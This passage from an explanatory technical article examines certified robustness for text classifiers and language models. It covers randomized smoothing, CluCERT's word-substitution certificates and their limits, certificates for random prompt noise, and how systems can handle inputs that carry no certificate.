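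The single run covers only certification, and the vote that chooses the label needs further runs. In the image test, runs for certification fell by a factor of 1,950, but total runs fell by a factor of 39, from 2,000 to 51. Calibration with a sample of 500 takes about a million more runs, but is done only once.

Another variant needs only one run because it takes both the label and the approval from the same altered copy. Its guarantee therefore applies to a random label, which can change when someone submits the same text again.

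With the image test's budget and the approval rates from AG News, sending every rejected text to the full certificate would take about 620 runs per text at a radius of one edit and 1,530 at three. Most of the saving disappears as the radius grows.

The guarantee is also an average, so error rates can differ between inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that at one radius about 12% of approvals for cats and deer were wrong, compared with 4% for ships. Mistakes were most common just above the threshold. A separate threshold for each class would reduce the imbalance but require a larger sample.

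The error rate is also an average over possible calibration samples. In 500 repetitions without an attack, each using 500 photographs, it averaged 5.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points. Roughly half of the samples therefore produced a threshold with an error rate above the 5% limit, usually by a small amount.

A more basic problem for spam is that the spammer also writes the unaltered messages, so they may not resemble the sample. The spammer can keep sending whichever kind passes the test most easily. Recalibrating on recent messages would help if the mix had drifted, but the spammer could then change the messages again. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend their method for uses that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large datasets or choosing which inputs to put through the check that needs more computation.

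### Changed words in prompts for large language models

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to large language models. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them. It then makes many copies of this shortened text, leaving some randomly chosen words alone and replacing the others with synonyms. A clustering program groups the copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group. The language model answers for each remaining copy, and the method takes a vote on the answers.

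The certificate uses the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts have different words. This distance is defined only for texts with the same number of words. Adding "honestly" to the front of "this film is good" moves every later word by one position, so all five positions would differ even if a blank were added to the end of the shorter text to make the lengths equal.

The proof depends on this too. If each copy keeps $s$ of $n$ words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of $d$ changed words is

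$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

If a text has 20 words, two of them changed, and each copy keeps four words, $\Delta$ is 37%. The calculation requires both texts to have the same $n$ word positions, so it fails if a word is inserted or deleted. A misspelling that leaves the spaces alone counts as one changed word, but "ch rming" splits one word into two.

The winning answer must lead by more than $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning. In the example, the lead must be 74 points if $\gamma=1$ but only 37 if $\gamma=0.5$. Wang and colleagues report larger guarantees and lower costs than earlier methods, on tasks including mathematics word problems.

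These guarantees may not hold for typos. In ordinary masking, the copies don't depend on the hidden words, so two texts that differ only in those words give identical copies. When the method substitutes synonyms instead, the replacement still depends on the original word. "Thoughtful" and "polite" may lead to similar replacements, but a synonym dictionary has no entry for "thuoghtful". The copies can then differ even where the method has replaced the changed word, so $\Delta$ no longer limits the effect of the attack.

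The radius also applies to the shortened text, not to what the user typed. Suppose the method reduces "the plot is slow but the film has a beautiful ending" to "slow film beautiful ending". If a typo in "beautiful" makes the language model rank "plot" above it, the shortened text becomes "plot slow film ending". One typo has changed the words in three of the four positions, so a certificate for two changed words would not cover it.

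### Certificates for random changes

A developer who is mainly worried about accidents can ask for a weaker guarantee. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) consider random changes to prompts. Some change the layout, while others add keyboard typos, invisible characters, look-alike letters or formatting marks to the text. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks in which the first token of the reply gives the label. For each task, they made 200 altered versions of each of 200 examples.

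Random changes can shift a model's scores in a consistent direction as well as scattering them. Suppose a positive score means a favourable review. One review scores −1 and another scores 2, and typos raise both scores by 1.5 on average. The first review now looks favourable. Subtracting 1.5 from every score corrects this, and finding that number doesn't require the correct labels. If typos raised the first score to 0.5 and lowered the second to −0.5, no constant correction could restore their original order. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues found tasks of both kinds, and some where random changes improved performance. They also developed a correction that varies with the input.

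Their certificates limit how far a score can move. For a set of $m$ texts, all the changes stay below

$$\epsilon=C+\sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\phi}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\phi$. Here $C$ is the largest average shift of any text's score, and $V$ is an upper limit on the variance, which measures how widely the scores scatter around their averages. A label is safe if its score is further than $\epsilon$ from the point where the decision changes. Subtracting a well-chosen constant lowers $C$ but leaves the second term alone. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and $\phi$ is 5%, that term is 0.9 for a single text and 8.9 for a hundred. The formula needs no Lipschitz constant, which is an advantage for transformers, but it becomes loose when it must cover many texts at once.

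Zhou and colleagues reserved 15% of their data for population-level certificates. These cover a model's behaviour across a whole population of prompts and random changes, so they don't guarantee its behaviour on a particular prompt. They also depend on future prompts and typos resembling those in the sample.

With 200 examples per task, 15% is only 30. As a rough guide, if a model's answers stayed stable on all 30 independent examples, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of such examples. Testing more altered versions of the same 30 would not lower that limit much. Such a figure may still be informative for a customer-service system that receives accidental typos, but it does not show that the system would withstand someone searching for a typo that changes its answer.

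### From a label to a written answer

Smoothing works only if many copies of a text can produce the same output. A classifier with four labels will usually produce a clear winner across a thousand copies, but a chatbot that writes a paragraph for each copy may produce a thousand different paragraphs, each with 0.1% of the vote. At a deletion rate of 90%, even a one-edit certificate requires a lead of more than 20 percentage points.

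Deleting words also destroys short questions. "What is the capital of France?" has six words, and about 53% of its copies would be empty. Zhou and colleagues note that smoothing applies largely to classification. They say their own approach could extend to other tasks because it limits changes in a model's internal outputs, but the tests they describe used classification labels.

A developer can turn free text into a label by keeping only part of the answer, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or whether the model refused a request. The certificate then covers only that part, so two replies can both count as refusals even if one of them reveals something harmful.

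A guarantee for the first token doesn't extend to the rest of the reply, since the altered prompt can affect every token the model generates. Even if each token had a 99% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, a 200-token reply would stay the same only 13% of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless changes of wording. A useful guarantee would have to cover the reply's meaning, which requires a definition of equal meaning that a proof can use. If another model judges whether the meaning is the same, typos or unusual wording may mislead it as well.

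### What to do without a certificate

A system receives only the input text, which someone may already have altered. If that text has a certified radius of three, every text within three edits of it gets the same label, including the unknown original if it was altered by at most three edits. If the text has no certificate, the system can't distinguish an attack from unaltered text that is hard to classify.

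Most uncertified texts will probably be ordinary. In the AG News test, the smoothed classifier labelled about 92% of the clean texts correctly, but its certified accuracy at three edits was 60.3%. Rejecting every uncertified text would therefore discard about 32 correct answers per 100 texts. Sending every uncertified text to human reviewers would mean checking 38% of the traffic.

An attacker can also try to remove a certificate without changing the label. With two labels and a deletion rate of 90%, certifying a text against three edits requires about 77% of the vote, but three edits could lower even a unanimous vote to 73%. The proof therefore can't rule out that three edits could remove any text's three-edit certificate.

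A system shouldn't accept uncertified texts as if they had passed. A spam filter could hold them in a separate folder, and a moderation service could send them to a slower check or a person. If the fast test rejected a text, the system could run the full certificate next, with a limit on how many checks one sender can trigger, since each takes thousands of runs. Where a mistake does little harm, as in sorting news by topic, the system can use the label anyway and record that it has no guarantee.
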